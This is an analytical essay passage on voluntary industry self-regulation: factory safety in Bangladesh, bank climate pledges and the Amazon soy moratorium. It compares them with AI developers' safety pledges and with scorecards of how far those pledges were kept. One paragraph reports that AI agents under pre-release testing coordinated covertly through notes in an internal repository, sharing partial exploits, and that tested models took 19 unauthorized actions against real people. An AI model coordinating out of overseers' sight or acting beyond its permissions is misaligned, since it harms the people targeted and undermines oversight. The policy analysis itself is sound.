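The Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013, killing more than 1,000 people, many of whom had been sewing clothes for Western brands. Within weeks, 40 brands and retailers signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions. The Accord was stronger than an ordinary pledge because signing it, though voluntary, created a contract. Engineers inspected the factories, and the brands had to make their suppliers carry out the repairs. If a brand didn't, the unions could take it to arbitration.

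Almost 30 companies, mostly American and including Gap and Walmart, set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. The Alliance also inspected factories and required repairs, but the companies ran it and the unions were not parties to it, so workers' representatives could not bring a claim against a member.

The Accord soon became by far the larger of the two. It had 220 brands by July 2015, and the factories it covered had more than 2 million workers by 2018, according to *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, a history by the International Accord, which now runs the agreement.

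In 2016 the two union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, began cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. In one case, they argued that the brand had not made its suppliers fix hazards in time. IndustriALL announced that this brand had settled for $2.3 million. Of this, $2 million was for repairs at more than 150 factories, an average of at most about $13,000 each, and the rest went to a union fund for workers. The terms kept the brand's name secret, so it avoided the embarrassment that is usually the penalty for breaking a pledge. The court's *Settlement of Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) records that the tribunal closed both cases in July 2018. By then the brands had met all the terms, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018).

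A contract can work without many lawsuits if companies believe the unions will sue, so two cases among some 200 signatories may not be too few. The payment was small for a global brand, but the other signatories faced a larger risk, because arbitrators might order them to pay for every late repair in their supply chains.

The Alliance apparently got most of its repairs done without union enforcement, which makes the value of the contract less obvious. When it closed in 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93 percent of repairs, including 90 percent of those most critical to saving lives, and that 428 factories had finished every major item on their original lists (Just Style, *Bangladesh Alliance releases final factory safety report*).

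But the figure comes from the Alliance itself and covers only factories still affiliated with it, so those it had cut off for refusing repairs no longer lowered the average. Many factories also supplied brands in both schemes, so the Alliance could count repairs that the Accord's engineers required anyway. The Garment Supply Chain Governance Project's *Interim Report* (2018), from an academic study of both schemes, found that workers reported better conditions, which suggests the progress was real. It is still unclear how well the Alliance would have done without the stricter Accord operating alongside it.

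The Accord also lasted longer. Brands renewed it in 2018, 2021 and 2023, and the current version runs for three years and then renews automatically for three more. The number of signatories fell to about 190 in 2018 and 175 in the first year of the 2021 agreement, but reached 300 in September 2026, after the program expanded to Pakistan. A local body, the RMG Sustainability Council, has carried out the inspections in Bangladesh since 2020.

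The RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) covers 1,773 factories. By the end of June 2026, inspectors had found 156,325 hazards there and confirmed that 81 percent had been fixed. They found almost two fifths of the hazards on visits after the first inspection, so a code has to require continued inspections to catch them.

The council also publishes the repairs factories report alongside those its inspectors have confirmed. For all hazards the figures are close, with 88 percent reported and 81 percent confirmed. For boilers, a newer part of the program, factories reported 73 percent of repairs as ready or finished, but inspectors had confirmed only 13 percent. Regular follow-up visits for boilers began only in June 2025, so much of the gap may be due to an inspection backlog rather than false reporting. Inspectors had found critical defects in 641 boilers.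 Factories had repaired about half of these and shut down the rest, most of them temporarily.

### Banking

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 with 43 banks and the backing of the United Nations Environment Programme. Members promised to cut the greenhouse gas emissions of the companies they finance to net zero by 2050, with any remaining emissions balanced by removals from the air. They had 18 months to publish their first targets for 2030. By 2024 the alliance had more than 140 members with about $74 trillion in assets.

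The Net-Zero Banking Alliance grew quickly partly because joining required little at first. Each bank chose its own targets, and the main deadlines were years away. In *Business as Usual* (2024), the economists Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez found that banks with net-zero pledges had not cut lending to the polluting sectors they had targeted any more than other banks had.

The alliance's members had to meet the standards of Race to Zero, a UN-backed campaign that tightened its rules on fossil fuels in 2022. Several large US banks threatened to leave because they feared lawsuits, and that October the umbrella group for financial alliances dropped the requirement to follow the campaign's standards. When INPO's members faced a similar challenge, they made their organization stronger.

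Membership then exposed banks to political pressure. In October 2022, 19 state attorneys general demanded documents from the six largest US banks about their role in the alliance. Texas, which bars public bodies from giving large contracts to companies that boycott the oil and gas industry, put members under review. Republicans in Congress investigated whether climate alliances broke antitrust law by coordinating competitors. In November 2024 Donald Trump won the presidential election, and Texas and other states sued three large asset managers over their climate policies.

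Goldman Sachs left the alliance on 6 December 2024. Wells Fargo followed on 20 December, Citigroup and Bank of America on 31 December, Morgan Stanley on 2 January 2025 and JPMorgan Chase on 7 January. Canada's largest banks began to leave ten days later, and several Japanese banks left in March.

In April the remaining members voted to drop the requirement to align their lending with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. HSBC still left in July, and Barclays and UBS in August. The alliance suspended its activities later that month, and on 3 October its members voted to close it.

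The dates alone don't prove that one departure caused the next, because the six US banks faced the same attorneys general and incoming president, and each might have left that winter anyway. The British departures are better evidence that some banks left because others had, since HSBC and Barclays were under less political pressure at home and stayed for another six months or more. Barclays said that, with most of the global banks gone, the alliance no longer had the membership to support its work. But both banks also do business in the United States, so American pressure may have affected them too.

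Departures can lead to more departures in at least two ways. A bank that stays benefits less from the alliance when fewer of its competitors follow the same rules, and it becomes a more conspicuous target for anyone who wants to attack the members. Looser rules did little about either problem. They eased the burden of complying, which was already light, but did not reduce the risk of being listed as a member.

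The banks that left said they would keep their own climate targets, which is a way to abandon a joint pledge without appearing to give up its aim. But within three months of leaving, Wells Fargo dropped its target of net-zero financed emissions by 2050.

### Which features went with better results

INPO and the Accord have the best records. Both sent inspectors to examine the hazards directly and could penalize companies that ignored them. Responsible Care and the banking alliance let members choose their own targets and could threaten them with little except expulsion. Andrew King, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, adds that effective programs have a forum where members can revise the rules. The banks used theirs to weaken their rules, so such a forum probably helps only when something else keeps members from doing that.

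The chemical industry's switch to outside certification comes closest to an experiment, because one feature of the code changed while most others stayed the same. The switch made no measurable difference, so an outside check may achieve little unless the inspectors measure the harm and a bad result has consequences. The Accord and the Alliance are also useful to compare, since they began after the same disaster in the same country. They suggest that companies can complete many repairs without a union contract, at least for five years and with a stricter scheme nearby.

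Four industries are too few to show which feature mattered, because the successful codes differed from the others in many ways. INPO had strict inspections, but it also had few members, limited competition, shared insurance and a powerful regulator. Companies that already mean to comply also have less reason to refuse penalties, so willingness to comply may lead to penalties rather than the reverse. Tougher penalties might not have saved the banking alliance, because a fine for leaving would have strengthened the attorneys general's argument that the banks were conspiring against the oil industry.

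The codes are least comparable to AI safety pledges in what they asked companies to do. Engineers knew before Rana Plaza that overloaded columns collapse and that locked exits kill people in fires, and they agreed on how to fix both. Nuclear operators could compare reactors that ran badly with ones that ran well. Frontier AI developers disagree about which abilities are dangerous enough to justify holding a model back, and no test can yet show that a powerful model is safe. An auditor can establish whether a developer followed its own procedures, but the chemical industry's auditors certified roughly the same thing.

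## What happens when some developers or activities are not covered

Every US nuclear operator joined INPO, so its inspections covered every reactor. AI pledges are much less complete. Even if every signatory kept its word, some companies, models, risks and countries would not be covered, and the pledge could push dangerous activity toward them.

The most obvious gap is that some companies never signed. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download, signed neither the 2023 White House pledges nor the 2024 Seoul pledges.

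A company that signs a pledge may still leave out some of its models, or some stages in a model's life. Several of the White House promises take effect only when a company releases a major model, but its own staff may use the model for months before that. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove the safeguards, and the company can't take the model back.

A promise to test models before release does not protect anyone from harm during the tests, and models have already caused trouble at that stage. In Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, two OpenAI researchers trace the attack on Hugging Face to early May, during tests of a model the company had not released. AI agents struggling with security tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board,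 where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up the work. In July, models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing them. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some safeguards.

A pledge can also cover a model but leave out a risk, as the New Delhi pledge left out loss of control. Some pledges have no signatories from a whole country. No Chinese company signed the White House promises. These gaps often overlap, so closing one may achieve little. If DeepSeek promised to test its models before release, people could still remove the safeguards from the copies they had downloaded.

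### Coverage and leakage

For many harms, the damage depends on the total amount of an activity and not on who does it. A hectare of forest is gone whichever company buys the crop that replaces it. The effect of a pledge on such a harm is

net reduction = C × R × (1 − L)

where C is coverage, the share of the harm that signatories cause, and R is the fraction by which they cut their part. L is the leakage rate, the share of that cut that reappears elsewhere because of the pledge. Suppose that signatories cause 80 percent of a harm and halve their part, but a quarter of the improvement leaks away. The total falls by 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 30 percent.

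Low coverage can weaken a pledge in two ways, because the pledge applies to less of the harm and there is usually more room for leakage. If signatories caused 40 percent of the harm and each cut its share by half, but half of that improvement leaked away, total harm would fall by only 10 percent.

In AI, the formula suits harms such as fraudulent emails and fake images. A developer that blocks them prevents little if fraudsters switch to another model. A company can also cause leakage on its own, for example by using a model internally because a pledge makes public release more expensive.

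### The Amazon soy moratorium

The best evidence on leakage comes from soy. In May 2006 Greenpeace linked three American traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to the clearing of millions of hectares of Amazon forest. By July, two Brazilian trade associations, whose members handled 90 percent of the Amazon soy trade, had promised that their members would not buy soy from newly cleared land there for two years. The associations kept renewing the promise and in 2016 extended it indefinitely. The promise originally covered land cleared after July 2006, but the parties later moved that date to July 2008.

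A working group of traders, environmental groups and government agencies used satellite images to look for soy on recently cleared land. It matched the fields with a public register of farms and published a list of violators each year. Traders had to check the list before buying.

*Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues, 2015) reports that nearly 30 percent of new soy fields in the Amazon replaced forest in the two years before the moratorium. By 2014 the figure was about 1 percent, although the area under soy had grown by 1.3 million hectares. Farmers could expand onto old pasture instead of clearing forest.

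But the moratorium covered only the part of a farm where soy grew. In Mato Grosso, the main soy state, Gibbs and colleagues found at least 627 soy farms that had cleared forest illegally during the moratorium. The traders had excluded only 115 farms for breaking its rules.

Deforestation was falling in much of Brazil at the time, partly because of new government policies. To isolate the moratorium's effect, Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil’s Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, compared land that suits soy with land that does not. They did this in the Amazon and in the nearby Cerrado, a region of savanna and woodland that the moratorium did not cover. In the Amazon, the yearly rate of clearing fell by 0.98 percentage points more on soy land than on other land. In the Cerrado the difference was 0.42 points, which the moratorium can't explain. The moratorium's effect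 is roughly the gap between these two numbers. The full model's estimate is 0.66 points a year.

The moratorium reduced forest loss on Amazon soy land by 35 percent, saving 1.8 million hectares over ten years, plus or minus 0.9 million. The benefit also depended on enforcement. Clearing fell by 1.53 percentage points where the working group monitored the land and the owner had registered the farm, but the study found no significant effect where neither was true.

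### Did the clearing move elsewhere?

Farmers kept clearing land in the Cerrado. Each year between 2007 and 2013, 11 to 23 percent of new soy fields there replaced native vegetation, and on its newest farming frontier the figure was nearly 40 percent. This alone doesn't prove leakage, because farmers might have cleared the same land without the moratorium.

If the moratorium had pushed farmers across the boundary, clearing on soy land should have risen more just inside the Cerrado than farther away. Heilmayr and colleagues found no such pattern, and no relative increase in unmonitored parts of the Amazon. But their method could miss leakage over long distances, for instance if higher soy prices led farmers all over Brazil to clear a little more land.

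Villoria, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation*, looked for this wider effect with a simulation of world farming and trade. They estimated that the moratorium saved 409,000 hectares in the areas it covered between 2011 and 2016. About 53 percent of this leaked to other parts of Brazil and about 3 percent went abroad. This leaves a net saving of

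409,000 × (1 − 0.56) ≈ 180,000 hectares

Little deforestation leaked abroad because American farmers replaced most of the missing soy by planting more on existing farmland. Much more leaked within Brazil because committed traders dominated the market around only 10 percent of the country's forests. Under a simulated rule covering every company that exports soy to the European Union, the protected share of forest rose to 15 percent, and leakage within Brazil fell to 43 percent.

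The simulation depends on assumptions about how farmers respond to prices, so the 53 percent figure is less certain than a direct measurement. Even if it is right, the moratorium saved forest overall. Researchers disagree more about how much it saved before subtracting leakage. The University of Cambridge reports that Florian Gollnow and colleagues, who traced traders' soy back to where it grew, credited company pledges with saving only 230,000 hectares between 2006 and 2015. That is about an eighth of the estimate by Heilmayr and colleagues for a similar period.

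Companies had also made pledges about the Cerrado, but with less effect. Mongabay's *To be effective, zero-deforestation pledges need a critical mass, study shows* (2022) reports that seven companies with about two thirds of the soy market there had promised to stop buying from newly cleared land, but had not kept the promise throughout their supply chains. If they had done so as effectively as in the Amazon, deforestation for soy in the Cerrado could have been 46 percent lower, according to TABLE's summary of Gollnow's study. The pledges would still not have covered more than half of the forest suitable for soy, because other traders had made none. Getting smaller traders to make pledges is therefore a separate task from getting larger ones to keep theirs.

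### Why the traders withdrew

Farmers disliked the moratorium because it was stricter than the law, which lets landowners in the Amazon clear up to 20 percent of their land. Mato Grosso responded by ending tax benefits for participating companies from 1 January 2026. The head of the state's soy producers' association, which opposed the moratorium, put these benefits at about 4 billion reais ($744 million) a year, according to Associated Press' *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land*. On 5 January the trade association representing Cargill, Bunge and ADM announced it was leaving. An environment ministry official said the moratorium had effectively ended.

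High coverage had helped to limit leakage, but it also meant that competitors were agreeing on what not to buy. *Sustainable soy* (Chandrasekhar, 2026) reports that the authorities were investigating the traders under anti-cartel law. A study in *Science* in July 2026 found that farmers in areas under the moratorium received about the same prices as their neighbors outside it, which is evidence against a cartel. However, the study's researchers included staff of WWF and Greenpeace, which supported the moratorium.

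On 12 August Brazil's Supreme Court ruled that both the moratorium and the state laws that punished companies for joining it were constitutional (Sá Pessoa, 2026, *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy*). The court also ended the lawsuits and antitrust proceedings, according to Folhapress' *STF extingue todos os processos sobre Moratória da Soja na Justiça* (2026). The traders could therefore legally revive their promise, but they would lose money by doing so.

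Cardoso (2026) reports in *Fim da Moratória da Soja pode ampliar destruição da Amazônia* that the *Science* study projects the end of the moratorium will lead to another 1.4 million hectares of clearing over ten years, or 14 percent more than the historical rate. Total deforestation could still fall if the government enforces its own laws, and traders may keep individual promises. But a single state's tax law was enough to end a moratorium that had lasted almost 20 years, with satellite monitoring and nearly the whole market taking part.

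### When one developer is enough

The leakage formula works poorly for a disaster that one company could cause alone. If five developers prevent their models from helping to make a biological weapon and a sixth does not, a terrorist needs only the sixth. What matters then is the chance that at least one developer causes a disaster. If the developers' risks are independent, this is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₆)

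where p₁ is the first developer's risk over some period, p₂ the second's, and so on. The table uses invented numbers to show how a pledge by five of the six might change the combined risk. The last column assumes that the risks are perfectly correlated, so that whatever causes a disaster at a careful company would also cause one at every less careful company.

| Risk at each developer | Combined risk if independent | Combined risk if perfectly correlated |
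|---|---|---|
| All six at 2% | 11.4% | 2% |
| Five at 0.5%, the sixth still at 2% | 4.4% | 2% |
| Five at 0.5%, the sixth at 6% | 8.3% | 6% |

If the companies' risks are independent, the pledge by five of them lowers overall risk by 7 percentage points, provided the sixth carries on as before. If the sixth company instead races to take advantage of the pledge, its own risk triples and more than half of that reduction is lost. Overall risk is still lower than it would be without the pledge, and would be higher only if the sixth company's risk rose above 9.2 percent.

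The answer changes a great deal if the developers' risks are correlated. Developers use similar training methods, so they may share a flaw that none of them has noticed. In the extreme case, the combined risk equals that of the least careful company. A pledge by the other five then achieves nothing, and it does harm if it leads the sixth to take even slightly more risk. The real figure is probably between the two columns, because some dangers, such as theft of a model's weights, depend mostly on one company's precautions, while others could come from a method they all use.

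No one knows the real risks or how an outsider would respond. The example also leaves out any help that signatories give outsiders. Signatories that publish their safety research may lower the sixth company's risk as well as their own.

### Which AI developers are covered

The gaps differ by pledge. The table covers the 2023 White House promises, the Seoul promises and the September 2026 White House accord. The last column shows whether METR lists a safety framework for each company.

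| Developer | Based in | White House 2023 | Seoul | Accord 2026 | Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | US | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | US | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | US | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral AI | France | No | Yes | No | No |
| Zhipu (Z.ai), MiniMax, 01.AI | China | No | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI | China | No | No | No | No |

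Of the 20 companies that signed at Seoul, METR lists six with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a policy for AI that runs on its devices. The list is undated, so some of these companies may have published frameworks since. The other 12 include all the leading American developers, so coverage is much better when measured by capability than by number of companies.

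The table leaves out promises made within China or to the European Union. DeepSeek and Alibaba were among 17 Chinese companies that signed a domestic industry body's safety promises in December 2024. When the EU opened its code of practice in 2025, Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

Signing a pledge is also a poor guide to how careful a company is. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute graded nine developers on safety, using public data and information from the companies. Anthropic came first with a C+. xAI failed with a score of 0.65, as did DeepSeek with 0.47 and Mistral with 0.33, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. Alibaba, which had signed none of the three pledges in the table, scored higher than xAI, which had signed two. The grades partly reward openness, so a careful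 but secretive company would score badly. According to the index, xAI's safety framework is fuller than before, but the reviewers complained that developers' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and truly independent audits (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*).

### The voluntary review scheme of August 2026

The US government tried to close one of these gaps in the summer of 2026 by asking developers to let officials examine their most powerful models before release. On 2 June President Trump ordered his staff to design a scheme within 60 days. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and some smaller companies discussed it at the White House on 4 August, and Nolan reports that those present agreed to it. Under the scheme, a developer may hand over a model for up to 30 days before release.

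The administration decided not to publish the terms. Reports suggest that the scheme covers models that are closed (the developer keeps the weights), have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either of the last two conditions. The June order lets the government classify the tests it uses to decide which models count, and leaves the decision to the director of the National Security Agency. The public also doesn't know which "trusted partners" will get early access to the models.

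Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Outsiders can't tell whether a company kept its word if they don't know what it agreed to. There may be good reasons to hide the details of a test for weapons knowledge, since a developer could train its model to pass, but it is harder to see why the list of participants or the definition of a covered model should be secret.

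Smaller and open-source developers fear that the scheme will favor the large companies that helped to shape it. Open-weight models appear to fall outside it, which spares their developers a delay of up to 30 days and could help them catch up. But some of these developers think exclusion is worse than the delay, because customers may prefer a closed model that looks "government-approved". Companies that want to take part don't know whether they can submit an open-weight model. The exclusion also applies to the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

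The scheme may cover a little internal use, because during a review the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and limit access by the company's own employees. But companies are supposed to submit models that are nearly ready for launch, so their staff could already have used them for months.

Participation is voluntary, and the order says that it creates no licensing requirement. A developer might still hesitate to refuse, because in June the government had effectively taken two Anthropic models off the market by placing them under export controls, and it allowed them back only after working with the company on security. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, called the new arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". If he is right, coverage among American developers of closed models could be high, but it would no longer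 depend on promises alone.

### Does restraint hand the lead to outsiders?

The most common argument against a pledge to slow down is that it helps whoever didn't sign. When the heads of four leading developers endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, David Sacks, a former Trump official, and others in Silicon Valley replied that this would let adversaries without such scruples catch up. Dario Amodei of Anthropic partly agreed. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those in authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If they slowed down any more, Chinese projects would pull ahead (Berkowitz).

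The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, though the gap depends on the measure. Nolan describes new Chinese open-weight models as "uncomfortably close" to the American frontier. That lead is too short for a long halt, but it would allow a brief delay or a modest slowdown.

Suppose American developers are six months ahead of Chinese developers, both have been advancing at the same rate, and the Chinese developers don't slow down. If the Americans stop completely, the Chinese catch up in six months. If the Americans continue at three quarters of their former speed, they lose three months of their lead each year, so it lasts two years.

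They might slow down, because they partly depend on the leaders. A developer that is behind can copy published methods, train its model on the answers of a stronger one, and learn from the leader which approaches work. It may also need American-designed chips. If v is the leaders' speed as a fraction of what it was, and k is the share of any slowdown that passes on to the followers, a lead of L months lasts

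L / ((1 − v)(1 − k)) months

With L = 6, v = 0.75 and k = 0.5, the lead lasts four years instead of two. Nobody knows the value of k. It is probably falling as Chinese developers do more of their own research, and it would be close to zero for a company that had everything it needed to continue alone.

The effect also depends on whether the leaders delay release or training. Delaying a release gives outsiders less to copy without slowing the leaders' research, so it may even lengthen their lead. But the leaders can still use the more powerful model internally, where most pledges are weakest. Delaying training avoids that danger but gives up some of the lead.

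The argument about China also assumes that outsiders are less careful than the signatories. The safety index only partly supports this. DeepSeek failed, but so did xAI and Mistral, and Z.ai and Alibaba did better than all three. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI paused, another American company could take the lead before a Chinese one did.

A shorter lead could be dangerous even if the outsider never gets ahead. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams that know they have a close rival take fewer precautions. American developers that had used up most of their lead might abandon the pledge and race. They would have more reason to keep the pledge if Chinese developers slowed down too, and Amodei concedes that there is a limit to how much pacing is possible without them. Three Chinese companies signed the Seoul promises, so international pledges can include Chinese developers,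 but those promises did not require anyone to lose ground to a rival.

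## How fully AI developers have carried out their pledges

Researchers who want to know whether AI developers kept their promises depend mostly on what the companies publish about themselves, because nobody outside a company can routinely watch it test a model or guard its computers. Outsiders can check some pledges in other industries more directly, since the US government counts cage-free hens and satellites photograph soy fields.

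### Scoring the White House promises

In the most thorough study of the 2023 White House promises, Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories on their 30 yes-or-no questions. They searched each company's blog posts, research papers, policies and model cards, and used an AI search tool to find pages they had missed. They counted only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or newspaper reports. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every question. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

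The researchers scored companies on public evidence that they had kept their promises. For example, as part of the promise to protect model weights, companies had agreed to set up "a robust insider threat detection program" to catch disloyal employees. Anthropic got the point because its Responsible Scaling Policy refers to such a program. Amazon did not, because the researchers found nothing about one that covered its Nova models. Amazon may still have a good program that it doesn't discuss, and Anthropic didn't have to show that its own program works.

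The average score was 53 percent, or 52 percent according to the summary of the version that Wang and colleagues published in October 2025. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 points, ahead of Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 77 percent. Apple came last with 13 percent, or four points, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The averages for the eight promises differ widely:

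| Promise | Average score | Companies at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% | 1 |
| Publishing reports on models | 64% | 0 |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 0 |
| Sharing information about dangers | 53% | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 6 |
| Helping with society's greatest problems | 35% | 5 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% | 8 |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | 11 |

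The figures in the last row come from the study's summary, which counts Palantir among the companies at zero, but the detailed tables give Palantir full marks. Using that score would raise the average to 23 percent and leave ten companies at zero, though protecting weights would still come last.

The top score is also inflated, because half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images but still received full credit for marking such output. The other eight averaged 84 percent, which is still the highest for any promise.

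### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Only the promise to publish reports on models requires disclosure, so a company could have fulfilled most of the others privately. It also has a good reason to say little about how it protects its model weights, since the details could help a thief.

Wang and colleagues still count a company's silence against it. They argue that the companies made these promises publicly, saying they aimed to earn public trust, and that many of the companies say they support transparency. They also point out that at least one company met each question about weight security. The others could probably have disclosed as much without helping anyone steal the weights.

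This is a fair reason to criticize the companies, but the scores still don't measure what they did. A zero is stronger evidence of a broken promise for some pledges than for others. A bounty for reporting weaknesses is useless unless outsiders know about it, so the eight companies with no visible program for their AI systems had probably not kept that promise. Salesforce, for example, took credit for its bug bounty program but didn't say it covered AI. The 11 zeros for weight security are much weaker evidence of a broken promise.

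The scoring could also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for any adequate step toward a promise, even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms makes child abuse harder to detect.

A year after the first pledges, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories directly what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she too found more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on sharing information or rewarding outside reports. The two studies broadly agree, but both rely on the companies' own accounts.

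### Early and late signatories

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45 percent. The first group's two extra months can't explain much of this gap, because the second group had more than 15 months before the cutoff. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's existing business better.

Six of the first seven signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the largest AI developers, and they averaged 74 percent. The seventh, Inflection, got 37 percent, below the later group's average. Being a large AI developer therefore seems to matter more than signing early, although this inference rests on one company. Membership itself earned points because the researchers accepted it as evidence that a company shared information with its rivals.

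### Who published a framework after Seoul

The main promise of the 2024 Seoul summit is easier to check, because a company either published a safety framework or did not. Of the 20 signatories, 12 published one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) concludes that the other eight failed to keep their promise. The eight include all three Chinese signatories, as well as IBM and Samsung, which had published only partial substitutes.

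The Seoul promise played little or no part in producing four of the 12 frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs by the month of the summit. Magic, a small developer of coding models, published one in July 2024, more than six months before it appeared on the list of signatories. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), these were still the only four frameworks in September 2024.

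The other eight policies appeared within about six months. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted all 12 by March 2025, although xAI's was still a draft. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), more than half of the 12 dated from 2025, so at least seven companies announced theirs within weeks of the February deadline.

Progress then stopped. The six companies that METR listed in March 2025 as having published no framework were still the only ones without one when researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, reviewed the frameworks late that year. Companies that missed the summit deadline had no new date to meet.

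### What the frameworks contain

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed how much the 12 frameworks bind the companies to do. They scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. A framework gets 0 percent on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100 percent for exemplary treatment. A company that says it "may consider" an action scores lower than one that says it will take it.

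Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, OpenAI got 33 percent, and Cohere came last with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The scores are low partly because the standard is high, since nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods. Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best existing framework on each criterion, and got 54 percent, three times the median. Most companies could score much higher by adopting measures that are already in other companies' frameworks.

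Some of the weakest parts of the frameworks concern promises the companies made at Seoul. The companies had agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, but every framework scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk the company would accept. OpenAI's framework, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but sets no limit on how likely such harm may become before OpenAI must hold a model back. The companies had also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't reduce enough, but most frameworks describe major steps such as pausing development in discretionary terms and leave it unclear who makes the final decision.

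These scores rate companies' written frameworks, so a careless company with a detailed framework would outscore a careful one with a vague framework. SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, which came third with 24 percent. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they favored G42.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on their conduct as well as their documents. The 37 indicators in the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) cover six areas and include tests for dangerous abilities, protection for whistleblowers, and lawsuits over harm to users. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, before the White House accord, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best. Each decided how much weight to give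 each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | B− |
| Meta | D+ | C− | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F | D |
| xAI | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D− |
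| Mistral | F | F | F | D− |

No company scored above a D+ for "existential safety", which means preparation for AI that could escape human control, including research on how to prevent this. The reviewers thought that even the leading companies had no credible plan for controlling the systems they were trying to build.

The Index is a poor measure of whether companies keep their pledges, because only a few of its indicators concern pledges. Z.ai promised a safety framework at Seoul and never published one, yet it got the same D− for safety frameworks as Alibaba, which never promised one. Both got that grade partly because reviewers gave them credit for having safety teams.

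One Future of Life Institute indicator tracks how far companies have put their frameworks into practice. More than a year after the Seoul deadline, it listed Anthropic and Meta as having most of the promised safeguards in operation, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still working on theirs. Anthropic's entry comes from its own survey answer, and the institute says it couldn't verify individual companies' claims.

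The reviewers complained most about promises to stop. By their account, four companies had weakened or dropped a pledge to pause if their models became too dangerous:

- Anthropic replaced a promise to pause regardless of its rivals with one to consider pausing under conditions that depend on them.
- OpenAI gave itself room to adjust its requirements if competitors behaved differently.
- Google DeepMind in effect dropped the pause promises in earlier versions of its framework.
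- Meta also retreated from its promise to pause.

The same four companies once barred military uses of their models but dropped those bans between 2024 and 2026, although Anthropic kept some limits.

Breaking with an earlier promise did not necessarily lower a company's grade. A company's policy can promise less than it used to and still be the most detailed in the industry. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but Anthropic got the same overall C+ as in the previous edition and still had the best grade for its framework.

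### Objections to the grades

The institute is a campaign group, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers share its concerns. They include Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of AI, and David Krueger, who founded the group Evitable. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation.

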